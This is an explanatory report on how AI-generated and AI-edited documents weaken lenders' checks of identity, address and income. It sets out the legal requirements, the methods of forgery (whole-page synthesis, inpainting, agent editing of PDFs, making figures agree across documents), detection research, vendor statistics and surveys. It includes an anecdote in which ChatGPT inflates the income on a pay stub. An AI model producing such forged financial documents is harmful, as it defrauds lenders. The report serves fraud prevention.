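# AI-generated documents and identity, address and income checks in consumer lending

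## What do lenders' document checks establish?

Consumer lenders have long relied on documents to establish who an applicant is, where the applicant lives and what the applicant earns. They usually ask for a driving licence or passport, a utility bill, some recent pay stubs and a few months of bank statements. Applicants now upload many of these as phone photos or downloaded files, which an employee or software inspects. Generative AI models, which produce text and images on request, have made such files cheap to fake or alter. FinCEN (2024), the financial-crime bureau of the US Treasury, warned that criminals use these models to reduce the cost, time and resources they need to get past identity checks.

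How much AI-generated documents weaken a loan decision depends on what the lender learns from each document. "Know your customer" (KYC) is a financial firm's legal duty to establish who its customer is, mainly to keep out money launderers, though people in the trade tend to use the term for all of the paperwork. Whether the customer can repay the loan is a separate question, covered by different laws where any exist. Proof of address, such as a utility bill, falls somewhere between the two.

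### One application, three checks

Joan Petrie, an invented applicant, works as a dental receptionist in Ohio and wants $9,000 to replace her car. She applies on the website of a bank where she has no account. The loan is unsecured, so the bank has no claim on the car if she stops paying.

To show the bank who she is, Joan types in her name, date of birth, address and Social Security number and photographs her driving licence. The state of Ohio issued the licence after looking at other documents, and the bank takes it as evidence that a person with this name and birth date exists. The licence has no information about her salary. Nor does the licence alone show that the person holding the phone is the person named on it, so a lender may also ask for a selfie to compare with the photograph.

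The bank accepts Joan's electricity bill as proof that she lives at the address on her form, but the bill is weaker evidence than it seems. The electricity company knows that it supplies power to a flat and that someone using the name Joan Petrie has agreed to pay for it. It may never have seen her identity papers, and it has no particular reason to care whether she lives there. The bill is some evidence of her address mostly because people seldom pay for electricity at places with which they have no connection.

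The remaining check is the affordability check, in which the lender assesses whether an applicant can repay, usually from evidence of income, assets and debts. Joan sends two pay stubs from her employer's payroll office and three months of statements from the bank that receives her wages. According to *How to spot a fake bank statement* (Jones, 2024), a guide from the fraud-detection company Resistant AI, underwriters read such statements for spending, savings history and income deposits. A careful underwriter also compares the stubs with the statements, since the net pay on a stub should appear as a deposit around payday. The statements also show Joan's name and address, so a lender may accept one for the address check.

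The bank can check Joan's existing debts without relying on her, because they appear on a credit report that it orders from a credit bureau. If she left an old car loan off her form, the bank would probably still see it. But unless the bank connects to payroll or account data, it has to check her income from copies that she supplies. Even if she is who she says she is, she could be earning half of what she claims.

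### What the law requires, and what is only custom

US law lets a bank verify a customer's identity with or without documents. *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR, 31 CFR 1020.220) requires a bank to collect each customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, normally before it opens an account. The bank must then verify enough to form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", but it can largely choose how. It may use documents, such as unexpired government photo identification. It may instead compare the customer's details with the records of a credit bureau or public database, check references with other financial institutions, or obtain a financial statement. It may also combine documents with these other methods. Its written procedures must set out the methods it uses and cover cases such as a customer who never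 appears in person or a type of document unfamiliar to staff.

The rule does not mention utility bills. The bank must collect Joan's address, but FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* explains that a bank need not establish the accuracy of every item, only of enough to reach the reasonable belief the rule requires. If Joan's licence and credit file agree, the bank could well approve her without proof of address. Its request for the electricity bill is its own policy. The same guidance, issued in January 2004, encouraged banks to obtain more than one document because counterfeit and fraudulently obtained documents were available.

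The rule also doesn't require a bank to keep a copy of the document it checked. A description that includes the document's number and dates is enough. This now looks like a weakness, because FinCEN reported in a 2024 alert that institutions often detect AI-generated identity documents by re-reviewing what customers submitted at account opening, and a bank that kept only descriptions has much less to review.

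The rule is also limited to banks, a term that includes savings associations and credit unions. A bank that buys a loan from a car dealer does not have to run the identity procedures on the borrower. But if the dealer makes the loan as the bank's agent, the bank must ensure that the dealer runs them.

A federal rule also covers borrowers' ability to repay, but it doesn't apply to Joan's loan. *Minimum standards for transactions secured by a dwelling* (12 CFR 1026.43), from the US consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, covers mortgages and most other consumer credit secured by a home. It requires these lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith determination that the borrower can repay. CFPB (2013) lists eight factors they must generally consider, including income or assets, employment status, current debts and credit history. They must verify the income they rely on with "third-party records",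 such as tax returns, wage forms, pay stubs or bank records. Unsecured personal loans have no general federal equivalent, so Joan's bank largely decides what evidence of income to ask for.

Third-party records include those prepared or reviewed by an appropriate person other than the borrower, the lender or the broker. A self-employed borrower's profit-and-loss statement qualifies if an outside accountant has reviewed it, but not if the only reviewer was a spouse who is not an accountant. Who delivers the record hardly matters. The CFPB's commentary lets the lender take pay stubs and tax transcripts from the borrower, as long as they are reasonably reliable. Because the test is who prepared or reviewed the record, a forged pay stub is not a third-party record, but a lender who looks only at the page may be unable to tell, and the rule does not require the lender to call the employer.

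In the underlying statute, the U.S. Code's *Minimum standards for residential mortgage loans*, Congress included a provision on income history because of the need "to safeguard against fraudulent reporting". In one case, the commentary also requires lenders to look beyond what a document appears to show. A lender who sees an unexplained $5,000 deposit may not treat it as income without some basis for doing so, since the money might come from another loan.

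The European Union is tightening both kinds of duty. Its new anti-money-laundering regulation requires firms to obtain a customer's usual place of residence, and will apply to new customers from July 2027, according to Mondaq, a legal-news service. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, a firm verifies identity with an official electronic identity, or with an identity document and, "where relevant", information from reliable and independent sources. The customer may provide that information, so a firm could still accept an uploaded bill, though the article doesn't mention bills. *Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026), a draft standard from the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, would put electronic identity first for remote customers and allow the identity document only as a fallback. These duties apply to more than banks, because the definitions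 that accompany the Official Journal of the European Union's *Identification and verification of the identity of customers and beneficial owners* (2024) count consumer creditors as financial institutions.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, the date Regulation Tomorrow (2023) gave when the directive came out. In Germany, the new law covers instalment loans, small loans and buy-now-pay-later plans, as Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026* explains. The head of an Austrian credit bureau said in *Gerhard Wagner* (2026), an interview published by trend, that the central question would no longer be only who the applicant is and how much credit they want, but above all whether they can afford it.

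Lenders must have the information behind that judgement "appropriately verified, where necessary through reference to independently verifiable documentation", according to the text reproduced by Lawplayer, a legal-text site. This appears stronger than the American "reasonably reliable", since a pay stub is independently verifiable only if someone could check it with the employer. But "where necessary" is open to interpretation, and Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* found that implementation still varied between countries two days after the start date.

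Britain, Australia and India also require lenders to carry out checks but give them some choice of evidence. British money-laundering regulations require firms to verify identity from a reliable source independent of the customer. They do not specify a utility bill, which firms ask for more because of industry guidance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires lenders to assess affordability and bars mortgage lenders from accepting the borrower's own word for income. Australian credit law requires lenders to take reasonable steps to verify an applicant's financial situation, but does not specify the same documents for every applicant.

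India comes closest to writing the utility bill into law as proof of address. If a customer's official identity document lacks a current address, the Reserve Bank of India's KYC directions temporarily allow a utility bill no more than two months old, but the customer must submit an updated official document within three months. Even in India, most applicants never need to provide a bill.

### What applicants lie about

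Suppose Joan earns $2,600 a month and alters her pay stub to show $4,100. This is first-party fraud, in which applicants use their own identity but misstate facts such as income. Her licence is genuine, her face matches it, and she lives at the address on the bill, so she will pass even the most thorough identity and address checks. Only the affordability check could detect the false income, and for unsecured loans American law mostly leaves that check to the lender.

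In identity theft, somebody else applies as Joan. The income on the form may be true, since it is Joan's, and her good credit record helps the thief. The identity check has to catch the false claim that the applicant is Joan. The address check matters too, because the thief wants to keep the bank's letters from reaching her. Jones notes that a stolen identity card may not be enough to open an account, so thieves may also forge bank statements to support it.

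A synthetic identity is an invented person whom a fraudster assembles from real and false personal details, such as a real Social Security number and a made-up name. Nobody by that name exists to receive an unexpected bill and complain, so the lender loses one of the more common warnings of identity theft. The fraudster may have to supply false papers for the identity, address and income checks, and those papers have to agree with each other. But this kind of fraud can also defeat checks that use no documents, because once the invented person has acquired a credit file, the application will match the credit bureau's records.

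A remedy for one kind of fraud can therefore be useless against another. Better selfie checks may stop many identity thieves, but they don't show whether Joan's pay stub is real.

### Why a copy counted as evidence

A copy of a pay stub used to be decent evidence of income, though never proof, because it was easy for an honest applicant to supply and hard to forge. A forger needed a convincing layout, matching fonts and figures that added up, and had to be willing to give a bank a false document that might later be produced in court. Many people with a false claim to make lacked the skill or decided against it. Lenders rarely contacted the employer or bank that had issued the document. A phone call takes staff time and delays the loan, and the expense was hard to justify on a $9,000 loan while the difficulty of forgery kept most false documents out.

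A pay stub is much weaker evidence of income when it is easy to forge, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 2 percent of applicants misstate their income, and 95 percent of honest applicants can send a suitable pay stub. If forgery is hard and only 5 percent of dishonest applicants can produce a passable stub, an honest applicant is 19 times as likely as a dishonest one to send a good-looking stub, and about 1 in 930 of the people who send one is lying. If forgery becomes easy and 80 percent of dishonest applicants can do it, the ratio drops to about 1.2, and about 1 in 59 is lying. That is close to the rate of 1 in 50 among all applicants, so the lender learns almost nothing from the stub.

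Ready-made templates are also pushing in that direction, alongside generative models. Jones reports that Resistant AI found 52,930 bank-statement templates for sale from 63 sellers, at an average price of $17.99. Resistant AI sells detection software, so it has some reason to count generously. Still, even a tenth of that number would mean that a forger no longer needs much skill, and filling in a template doesn't require AI.

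When documents are easy to forge, a lender who still accepts copies has to rely more on inspecting them. A check's detection rate is the share of false documents it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine documents it flags. Each rate means little without the other, since a lender who flagged every pay stub would have a detection rate of 100 percent. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applications contain a false pay stub, and the lender's check has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The check flags 180 of the false stubs and misses 20. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 genuine stubs, so nearly three out of four flagged stubs are genuine.

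## How do generative models make false financial documents?

Forgers can use generative models in three main ways. In full synthesis, an image model generates a whole document from scratch. In inpainting, it replaces a small region of a real image, such as one figure on a pay stub. Forgers can also use an AI agent (a language model that can operate software tools) to change the text inside a native PDF, a file that a bank or employer issued electronically. These methods leave different evidence, so a lender who catches one may miss another.

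### Generating the whole page

A diffusion model, a common kind of image model, learns from a very large number of captioned pictures how to remove noise from an image a little at a time. Given a user's description, the model starts from random noise and removes it until a picture that fits the description remains. It can produce a plausible electricity bill, even for a customer or account that doesn't exist, because its training pictures included documents of that sort.

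A fully synthesised document preserves nothing from a genuine one. The layout and logo are approximations, and the forger or the model has to invent every transaction. This used to make such documents easy to recognise. In *What does AI-generated document fraud look like in 2026?*, Lara (2026) recalls spotting them within seconds as an analyst at the fraud-detection company Inscribe. The tables lined up like a spreadsheet, the amounts were round, and the payee was "grocery store" where a real statement would say Walmart. PCBB's *Fighting AI Document Fraud* (2026), a newsletter article for community banks, lists other errors, such as account numbers that change from page to page, running balances that don't add up and transactions dated on days when banks were closed.

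Image models also used to garble small text. Lemonnier (2026) reports in *Global Document Fraud Report 2026*, from Resistant AI, that they could manage little more than receipts, which are simple and have no standard layout, until Google released Nano Banana Pro in November 2025. That model produces bank statements and utility bills with few garbled words, and it corrects the totals when a user adds a line. Inscribe's founders, Burke and Burke (2026), wrote in *2026 State of Document Fraud* in January that many AI-generated documents were unconvincing under close inspection, then added in July that this was "no longer accurate". Both vendors benefit from alarm about fraud, but their change of view is more credible because both had previously played down this threat.

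A person would hardly notice some of the remaining errors. Burke and Burke describe a bank statement that had none of the usual visual flaws but kept repeating the same three digits in its transaction descriptions.

Full synthesis mainly threatens checks that accept a photo or scan. The output is an image without the text and internal structure of a bank's own PDF, but a lender who accepts phone photos has no reason to expect that structure. Refusing all photos could exclude many honest applicants who may have nothing better to send. Lemonnier found that only 26.6 percent of the images and scans that Resistant AI examined were of documents with a PDF alternative. Proof of address looks especially vulnerable because a utility bill is short and contains little arithmetic.

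### Changing one field

Inpainting keeps almost all of a genuine document. The user marks a region of a photo, and the model generates new pixels that fit both the request and the surroundings. An edit can cost about one cent. If Joan used inpainting to change $2,600 to $4,100 on her pay stub, the new digits would ideally match the original typeface and the slight shadow on the paper. Her employer's logo, the creases and the grain from the phone camera would be real.

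The older method was to cover a figure or paste another over it, which tended to leave a visible or measurable edge. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) surveys 53 publications on false identity documents and sorts the forgeries into four classes by the capability they require. The first and least demanding class consists of screen photos, printed copies and manual text changes, which leave screen patterns, printing dots, wrong font weights or breaks in the background. Forgeries in the second class copy regions from other genuine documents of the same type, so the typeface is right, but the borders of the pasted region may not match in noise or lighting. The third class is localised AI edits, and the fourth is full synthesis. Models used for AI edits have learned to match fonts, spacing and background, so they leave fewer of the familiar traces.

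Generated documents still contain traces of their origin, but these are spread unevenly across the page. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used several image models to regenerate photos of documents and ordinary scenes, then ran detectors on 25 regions of each picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most suspicious region of a document scored on average 0.327 higher than the centre, compared with 0.241 for ordinary scenes. Regions dense with text gave the most evidence. Many detectors examine only the centre of a page and could easily miss a forgery. The problem is presumably worse when a forger has changed only one field, but Fu and colleagues did not test that in this experiment.

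Inpainting can also leave errors that anyone might notice. Das and colleagues show examples with mismatched fonts, overlapping characters and badly filled backgrounds, and report that non-Latin text is a recurring weakness. The arithmetic may also be wrong. If Joan changes the monthly pay on her stub but forgets to change the year-to-date total, the two figures won't agree, even if the image itself has no visible flaws.

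Inpainting is a particular threat to the affordability check, since one false figure on a genuine pay stub is enough to mislead the lender.

### Editing the text of a PDF

A native PDF stores text as characters, along with the font and position of each one. It may also contain bookmarks, dates and the name of the program that made it. If someone changes the characters, the PDF viewer draws the new text as sharply as the old, so there are no generated pixels for an image detector to find.

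AI agents can now do this editing. *Agents That Edit Documents* (Simiao Ren and colleagues, 2026) showed that coding agents can make requested changes to real financial PDFs. In a later study, *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents altered the whole set of papers that a loan applicant might send. The study began with 47 genuine files, which the first author had downloaded from 12 banks, employers and other issuers. The agents used the team's own editing tool to replace the author's identity with those of three fictitious applicants. Some edits failed, so the agents produced 134 files instead of the 141 needed for three complete sets. The edited files kept the issuers' fonts and layouts, and the agents left all amounts, dates and balances unchanged.

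The forged files often contained contradictions, either within one file or between files. A statement might show one account number in its summary and another in the details, or two tax forms might give different taxpayer numbers for the same person. Ren and colleagues knew of these errors and kept them. Of the 132 files the study's reviewers assessed, 23 contained an internal contradiction, 78 contradicted only another file in the set, and the team found no contradiction in the other 31. Some pay stubs still had the original holder's name in their bookmarks. These faults came from one editing process. A more careful one might avoid them, but the team did not test a fully consistent set. The researchers work for Scam.ai, which sells detection products.

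Editing software can leave further traces in the file. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026), a study using artificial certificates, includes forgeries in which the software added its own font, saved an extra revision or recorded its name and the date of the change. These traces don't prove forgery, because a genuine issuer may add a revision when it signs a file, and Lemonnier notes that many issuers use Acrobat or Photoshop themselves. Professional forgers can supply correct metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file.

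PDF editing threatens lenders who require the original file but judge it mainly by its appearance. An applicant can use it to pass the affordability check without changing any amounts, for example by putting her own name on a better-paid colleague's pay stubs and bank statements. The figures would still add up because they would all be real.

### Making the documents agree

A careful underwriter compares documents, so a forger who changes one may have to change several. Suppose Joan's employer pays her twice a month, and she inflates her salary on two pay stubs. She also has to change the tax, net pay and year-to-date totals on both. Then she has to raise all six wage deposits on her three months of bank statements, along with every running balance after the first deposit, and each statement's opening balance has to equal the previous closing balance. Doing this by hand is tedious, and a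 single slip could expose the fraud.

Language models make it much easier to forge a consistent document, because they can calculate the figures that depend on a new salary and write plausible transactions to match. In *Warning*, a January 2026 post on the blog Frank on Fraud, a fraud specialist describes trying this with a fake pay stub from a document-sharing site. He asked ChatGPT to put it in his name with an exorbitant income, and the chatbot also updated the withholdings. This took about 90 seconds. He tested only one document, and no lender assessed the result, but the test shows that a user may not need to know which other figures have to change.

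Fraudsters can also use AI to make other evidence match the false documents. Burke and Burke interviewed the chief risk officer of Coast, a company that checks the finances of business customers, who said that verification calls were no longer a useful signal. An applicant can now ask a chatbot for a script and sound knowledgeable about an invented business. Fraudsters also use AI to build websites for these businesses in minutes.

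Still, the documents in a generated set aren't automatically consistent with one another. In the study by Ren and colleagues, agents produced files that passed the team's checks individually, but most of the reviewed files disagreed with something else in the set. Even a perfectly consistent set can still conflict with Joan's credit report or her employer's payroll records, which it cannot alter.

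### The older trade in templates

Fraudsters could buy convincing documents long before image models could draw them. Websites sell templates, which are editable imitations of issuers' documents, and the buyer types in a name and some figures. Lemonnier counts more than 350,000 templates on over 160 websites, at an average price of $28.29. They cover 65 types of document, whereas Jones counted only bank statements. Lemonnier attributes part of the growth since 2024 to better cataloguing.

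Burke and Burke describe a British site that sells payslips with figures calculated from the customer's salary, delivers PDFs the same day and offers unlimited changes. A person with no technical skill and a modest budget could therefore already buy a false document with consistent figures. AI saves that buyer perhaps $30 and some waiting, and removes the risk of dealing with a criminal seller.

For lenders, the more important change may be that each AI-generated document can differ from the last, which makes comparison with earlier fakes less useful. Fakes made from a template repeat the same quirks across many applications, and Lara says she learned to recognise them much as one recognises handwriting.

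It is often hard to tell how much AI a forgery service uses. OnlyFake, an underground site, sold false passports and driving licences for about $15 each and advertised its use of "neural networks". Das and colleagues report that its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 "AI-generated" documents. But in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) suspects the site relied mainly on templates and used AI, if at all, for details such as portraits, signatures and backgrounds. Sample images from a similar service, VerifTools, contained traces of ordinary image-editing software.

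Forgery now takes less skill and time, and one person can make many more documents. A chatbot can also help a novice forge a document without generating or editing it, by teaching them to use Photoshop. Burke and Burke think this may be AI's most underappreciated effect on document fraud.

Other things a fraudster may need have not become cheaper in the same way. An image model can invent a Social Security number, but it cannot supply one that matches a real person's credit file. A fraudster still has to steal or buy that information, although a stolen identity can sell for as little as $3, according to a July 2025 press release on Business Wire. The fraudster also needs a usable bank account to receive the loan. These accounts are sold separately, and Lemonnier found more than 160,000 for sale that had already passed identity checks. Changing an employer's records would require access to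 its systems or help from an insider.

These obstacles matter much less to Joan than to an identity thief. She already has a genuine identity, a bank account and a job, so she lacks only a false pay stub. Cheaper forgery therefore probably helps first-party fraud the most.

### How much of the fraud is editing?

Fully AI-generated documents are a small share of the document fraud that vendors detect. In 2025, they made up less than 5 percent of the fraudulent documents that Inscribe found, according to Burke and Burke. One in five flagged documents showed signs of a template. Template fraud was still two to three times as common as full AI generation in the first half of 2026. In a sample from Resistant AI, AI-generated documents accounted for about 5 percent of fraud-related rejections, according to Lemonnier.

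It's less certain that AI-assisted editing accounts for much of the rest. Inscribe's chief executive told Frank on Fraud that it was "the real issue right now", and that people were using AI to clean up fonts, alignment and wording and to make documents internally consistent. He is well placed to know, and it makes sense that a forger would start from a real document when one is available. But his company's report calls AI-edited documents "unmeasurable in aggregate". A changed balance may show that somebody edited a statement, but not whether they used AI.

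Undetected fraud could shift the proportions of edited and wholly generated documents in either direction. Lara finds genuine documents with AI-altered fields consistently harder to catch than wholly generated ones, because most of their content is real. If she is right, vendors' counts probably miss more of the edited documents.

### Why a licence is harder to fake than a pay stub

Vinogradov's study gives the best reason to doubt that image models can forge everything. For a graduate degree, he tested several families of models on identity documents and examined the results as a document examiner would. When he asked for whole documents, the models produced unreadable text, deformed hands and suspiciously clean cards. Several models put bears on Californian driving licences, apparently because a bear is a symbol of the state.

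He then gave the models more help. In one experiment, he supplied a clean image of a document and asked ten models to make it look like a photo of a document lying on a table or held in someone's hand. They smoothed over the security features, deformed letters and got the size of the card wrong. In another, he asked models to replace the portrait and imitate the issuer's printing or engraving. The new portraits looked like digital photos with artificial grain. The models also damaged tiny print and background patterns outside the area he had told them to change. Added text often had the wrong font or spacing and sometimes corrupted the genuine text beside it.

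Vinogradov concludes that these models pose a limited threat where a lender examines materials and textures. His evidence is one person's qualitative judgment of selected examples. He reports no error rates and did not submit the forgeries to a working verification system. He also warns that a blurred or compressed photo can hide the details that reveal a forgery, and that some verification platforms seem to check little beyond general appearance.

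Identity documents are hard to fake because of how governments make them. A government may engrave the portrait into polycarbonate with a laser, print the background by several methods, and add holograms or inks that glitter as the card moves. Each process leaves its own fine texture. Genuine cards of the same type also share a fixed layout and should look nearly the same, which gives examiners a clear standard for comparison. Some documents contain a chip that a suitable reader can authenticate.

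A pay stub has almost none of this. Each employer or payroll company chooses its own layout, and Joan's bank may never have seen a stub from her employer. Hers may have existed only as a PDF until she printed it on ordinary paper. Vinogradov faulted the false licences for looking digital, which is normal for a pay stub. His results therefore offer lenders little reassurance about income documents or utility bills.

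Newer models have weakened Vinogradov's findings about text more clearly than those about security printing. Nano Banana Pro, which Lemonnier credits with nearly flawless bank statements, was among the models that degraded security features in Vinogradov's tests. In tests for *IDSPACE* (2026), a study of software that generates sample identity cards, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 changed all the personal details as instructed but also noticeably altered the card's background. This supports Vinogradov, but OpenAI has since released GPT-Image-2, which he did not test. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), a paper on detecting false images, found that GPT-Image-2 produced cleaner textures and fewer low-level traces than earlier models. That comparison covered images in general, so it does not show whether the model can imitate engraving or a hologram.

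However, a forged licence may not need to be that good to pass a photo check. Das and colleagues used generative editing to make 140 false identity cards, printed them on plain plastic without genuine security features, and photographed each with four devices. They then tested nine publicly available detectors and general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on these photos and 136 photos of genuine cards. At their default settings, the nine missed between 24 and 37 percent of the false cards. When the researchers made each system strict enough to catch 99 percent of the false cards, it also flagged at least 73 percent of the genuine ones. The test did not include lenders' commercial systems, and the general-purpose models were from 2025.

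## How common is the fraud, and what does it cost?

False income claims cost lenders money long before generative AI, and economists have measured that fraud better than anyone has measured fraud with AI-generated documents. The evidence on AI-generated documents comes mainly from companies that sell detection software, a widely quoted survey and a few criminal cases. It suggests that some applicants use AI to deceive lenders, but gives only a rough idea of how many do and very little idea of what the fraud costs.

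### Overstated income before generative AI

The best evidence on false income claims comes from American mortgages in the 2000s. Many lenders at the time offered low-documentation loans, where borrowers stated their income and the lender did little to verify it. People in the industry called these "liar's loans".

*Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion* (Mian and Sufi, 2017) compares the incomes on mortgage applications with tax data for the same neighbourhoods. It covers 3,014 zip codes, which contained 35 percent of Americans and almost half of all mortgage debt. Between 2002 and 2005, incomes on applications grew on average two percentage points a year faster than incomes in the tax data, creating a gap of about 6 percent over the three years.

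Mian and Sufi found evidence against an innocent explanation for the gaps, that better-paid people were buying homes in poorer areas. People who moved into the zip codes with large gaps had no better credit scores than the existing residents. Wages there later grew more slowly than elsewhere, and mortgage defaults rose steeply from 2005 to 2007. Census data also showed the real incomes of recent buyers with mortgages falling slightly in the early 2000s, while mortgage applications showed them rising by 3.7 percent a year. Three other economists, Adelino, Schoar and Severino, had taken the application incomes at face value and concluded that a shift of credit towards riskier borrowers did little to drive the boom.

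Fraud therefore seems the more likely explanation, but a neighbourhood's average gap doesn't show how many applicants exaggerated, or whether the borrower or the broker made up the figure. Many applicants would not have needed to forge anything, because the lender didn't ask for proof.

*Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) used data on individual borrowers, from all 721,767 mortgages that one large American bank funded between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70 percent of the loans had low documentation. The paper first measured how income varied with age, credit score, neighbourhood and other factors among borrowers who had proved their incomes. It then used this pattern to predict the incomes of low-documentation borrowers, leaving out the self-employed, who may choose such loans because their income is hard to prove. On average, low-documentation borrowers reported 28.7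 percent more than predicted, and the median was 20 percent. An exaggeration of 28.7 percent would turn Joan's $2,600 a month into about $3,350.

The predictions explained only about 7 percent of the variation in income among borrowers who had proved theirs, so they could not identify individual liars. The estimate also assumes that low-documentation borrowers did not really earn more than similar borrowers who supplied proof. Repayment records give the estimate some support. Borrowers with full documentation who earned more than predicted were slightly less likely to fall behind on their payments, but low-documentation borrowers who came through brokers were more likely to fall behind if they reported more than predicted. Among these brokered borrowers, an increase of one standard deviation in unexplained income was associated with a rise of 4.0 percentage points in the chance of being at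 least 60 days late. The rise was 1.4 points when Jiang and colleagues compared loans on the same terms. Much of the difference came from the larger loans that a higher stated income could secure.

These findings suggest that asking borrowers for proof used to help lenders avoid bad loans. Low-documentation loans had delinquency rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than documented loans from the same sales channel, and differences the bank could see, such as credit scores, explained almost none of the gap. If AI makes pay stubs easy to forge, documented loans could start to perform more like low-documentation ones.

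The effect would probably be smaller than in the 2000s. The bank in the study relied heavily on brokers, whose pay depended mainly on how many loans they arranged, and it sold most of its loans to investors. House prices then collapsed. Also, some people who would exaggerate on a form might hesitate to send a forged bank statement.

Some mortgage borrowers also appear to overstate their assets. *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015) found that many more borrowers reported assets just above round-number thresholds than just below them. Those just above a threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, in a sample where the average delinquency rate was 20 percent. Where the lender had not verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points. Misreporting may not have caused all of the extra delinquencies, since people who misreport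 their assets may be riskier borrowers in other ways.

### What a detection company counts

Inscribe flagged about 6 percent of the documents it processed in 2025, according to Burke and Burke. The rate was between 4 and 7 percent for most types of document but notably higher for utility bills, perhaps partly because applicants who have recently moved "fix" the address on a bill without thinking of it as a lie. Of all altered documents, 91 percent had changes to financial details.

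Inscribe's 6 percent figure is a share of documents, not of loan applicants, and an applicant may send several. The documents come from Inscribe's own customers, which are banks, credit unions and other lenders that chose to pay for fraud detection, perhaps because they had more fraud than most. Some of them lend to businesses.

A flagged document may also be genuine. A check that catches 90 percent of false documents and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones would flag about 6 percent of all documents even if only 1.2 percent were false. Inscribe's software may be much more accurate than this, but the flag rate alone is not enough to establish that. The true rate of fraud could also be higher than the flag rate if the software misses many false documents.

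Frank on Fraud reported that AI-generated fraudulent documents increased by "nearly 500%" between April and December 2025. Burke and Burke describe a nearly fivefold increase in monthly volume, or about 400 percent, and mostly measure the increase from May rather than April. In more recent data, Lara found a fourfold increase between June 2025 and May 2026, with the highest levels in the latest months.

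Some of this growth may reflect better detection. Inscribe launched its detector for AI-generated documents in April 2025, so the comparison starts when the product was new. Burke and Burke explain that changes in the metadata left by AI tools temporarily reduced the detector's coverage during 2025, and that Inscribe added new detectors later that year. But the rise has lasted about a year, and Lara points out that a single fraud ring would be more likely to cause a spike.

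AI-generated documents can increase rapidly and still make up a small share of fraud. Suppose a group of lenders receives 6,000 false documents a month, of which 20 are AI-generated in April and 120 in December. The number of AI-generated documents has grown sixfold, but their share of the false documents has risen only from about 0.3 percent to 2 percent. The other 5,880 in December come from templates, ordinary editing software and other methods.

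The total in this example stays at 6,000, so the 100 additional AI-generated documents have replaced other forgeries. Lenders would be no worse off unless the new ones were harder to catch. The harm from AI depends on how many people forge a document, or get away with forging one, only because of it. Vendors' growth figures don't measure either number.

Inscribe's figures for AI's current share are hard to reconcile. Since April 2026, AI-generated documents have made up more than 0.1 percent of all documents processed each month. But templates accounted for a fifth of flagged documents in 2025, or about 1.2 percent of all documents. Template fraud was two to three times as common as AI generation in 2026, so if the template share had not changed, AI-generated documents should be around 0.4 to 0.6 percent of the total. Template fraud may have fallen, or Inscribe may count it differently for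 different purposes. Either way, wholly generated documents appear to be well under 1 percent of the documents Inscribe processes. This excludes AI-edited documents.

Burke and Burke project that fraud using AI-generated documents could become about as common as template fraud by the end of 2026. They call this scenario conservative, although it assumes faster growth than their other one.

### Did one in five Australians fake their mortgage papers?

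A survey reported in October 2026 did not separate people who used AI to prepare truthful documents from people who used it to falsify them, so it does not show that the fraud is far more common than described above. Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) explains this limitation, but the survey does not support its headline.

*Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (Martin, 2026) reports on an online survey of 1,018 people, in which 18 percent said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan. Respondents could choose more than one type of document. Ten percent mentioned bank statements, 9 percent employment documents, 6 percent payslips or other proof of income, and 3 percent a rival lender's rate offer, which borrowers can use to negotiate. The Australian research platform OurTop10 published the survey,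 and the survey company PureProfile ran it.

Martin paraphrases the survey question instead of quoting it, and small differences in wording could matter a lot. Someone who asked a chatbot to draft an employment letter for a manager to sign, or to summarize a year of transactions for a broker, has used AI to create a loan document. Honest reasons to alter a bank statement are harder to think of, but answers to a question that combines "create" with "alter" don't show which one a respondent did. Some respondents may also have answered the online survey carelessly.

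It's also unclear whom the survey represents. Information Age describes the respondents as borrowers, while Martin describes them as a nationally representative sample. Many Australians have never applied for a mortgage, so if 18 percent of the whole population had done this, the rate among applicants would be considerably higher.

The age breakdown raises another problem. The survey found rates of 56 percent for Gen Z and 36 percent for Millennials, who together cover people up to 45. Even if nobody older had used AI, an overall rate of 18 percent would mean that these two generations made up less than half of the sample, and at most 39 percent if they were equal in size. That is possible in a sample of existing borrowers, who may be older, but less plausible in a nationally representative one. Perhaps the age figures cover only some of the respondents.

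Australians also admitted to inaccurate mortgage applications before these tools existed. SBS's *One-third of Australians don't tell the whole truth on mortgage applications* reports that 67 percent of the 907 borrowers in an older survey by the investment bank UBS called their application "completely factual and accurate". Some of the people who now use AI to exaggerate might have done so without it, in which case AI may mainly have changed their method.

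Young Australians seem relatively tolerant of inflating income on mortgage applications. FICO (2025), which sells analytics software to lenders, found that 52 percent of Gen Z respondents considered it acceptable or routine, compared with 29 percent of all respondents. The survey measured attitudes, and many people who excuse inflating income would not do it themselves.

### Criminal cases

Police investigations could provide better evidence than surveys, because officers can seize a suspect's phone or computer and find out how a document was made. But in most cases reported so far, the use of AI is only alleged or isn't mentioned.

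In the largest case, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's biggest home lender, reported itself to police in early 2026 over about A$1 billion of home loans that it suspected borrowers had obtained by fraud. MPA's *Commonwealth Bank uncovers $1bn in suspected home loan fraud*, which relays reporting by the Australian Financial Review, describes a review that found potentially doctored applications, some of them AI-generated. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank reports itself to police over possible $1 billion mortgage fraud* describes some documents only as "believed to be made with artificial intelligence". The use of AI is therefore alleged, and it would be wrong to call the whole A$1 billion AI fraud.

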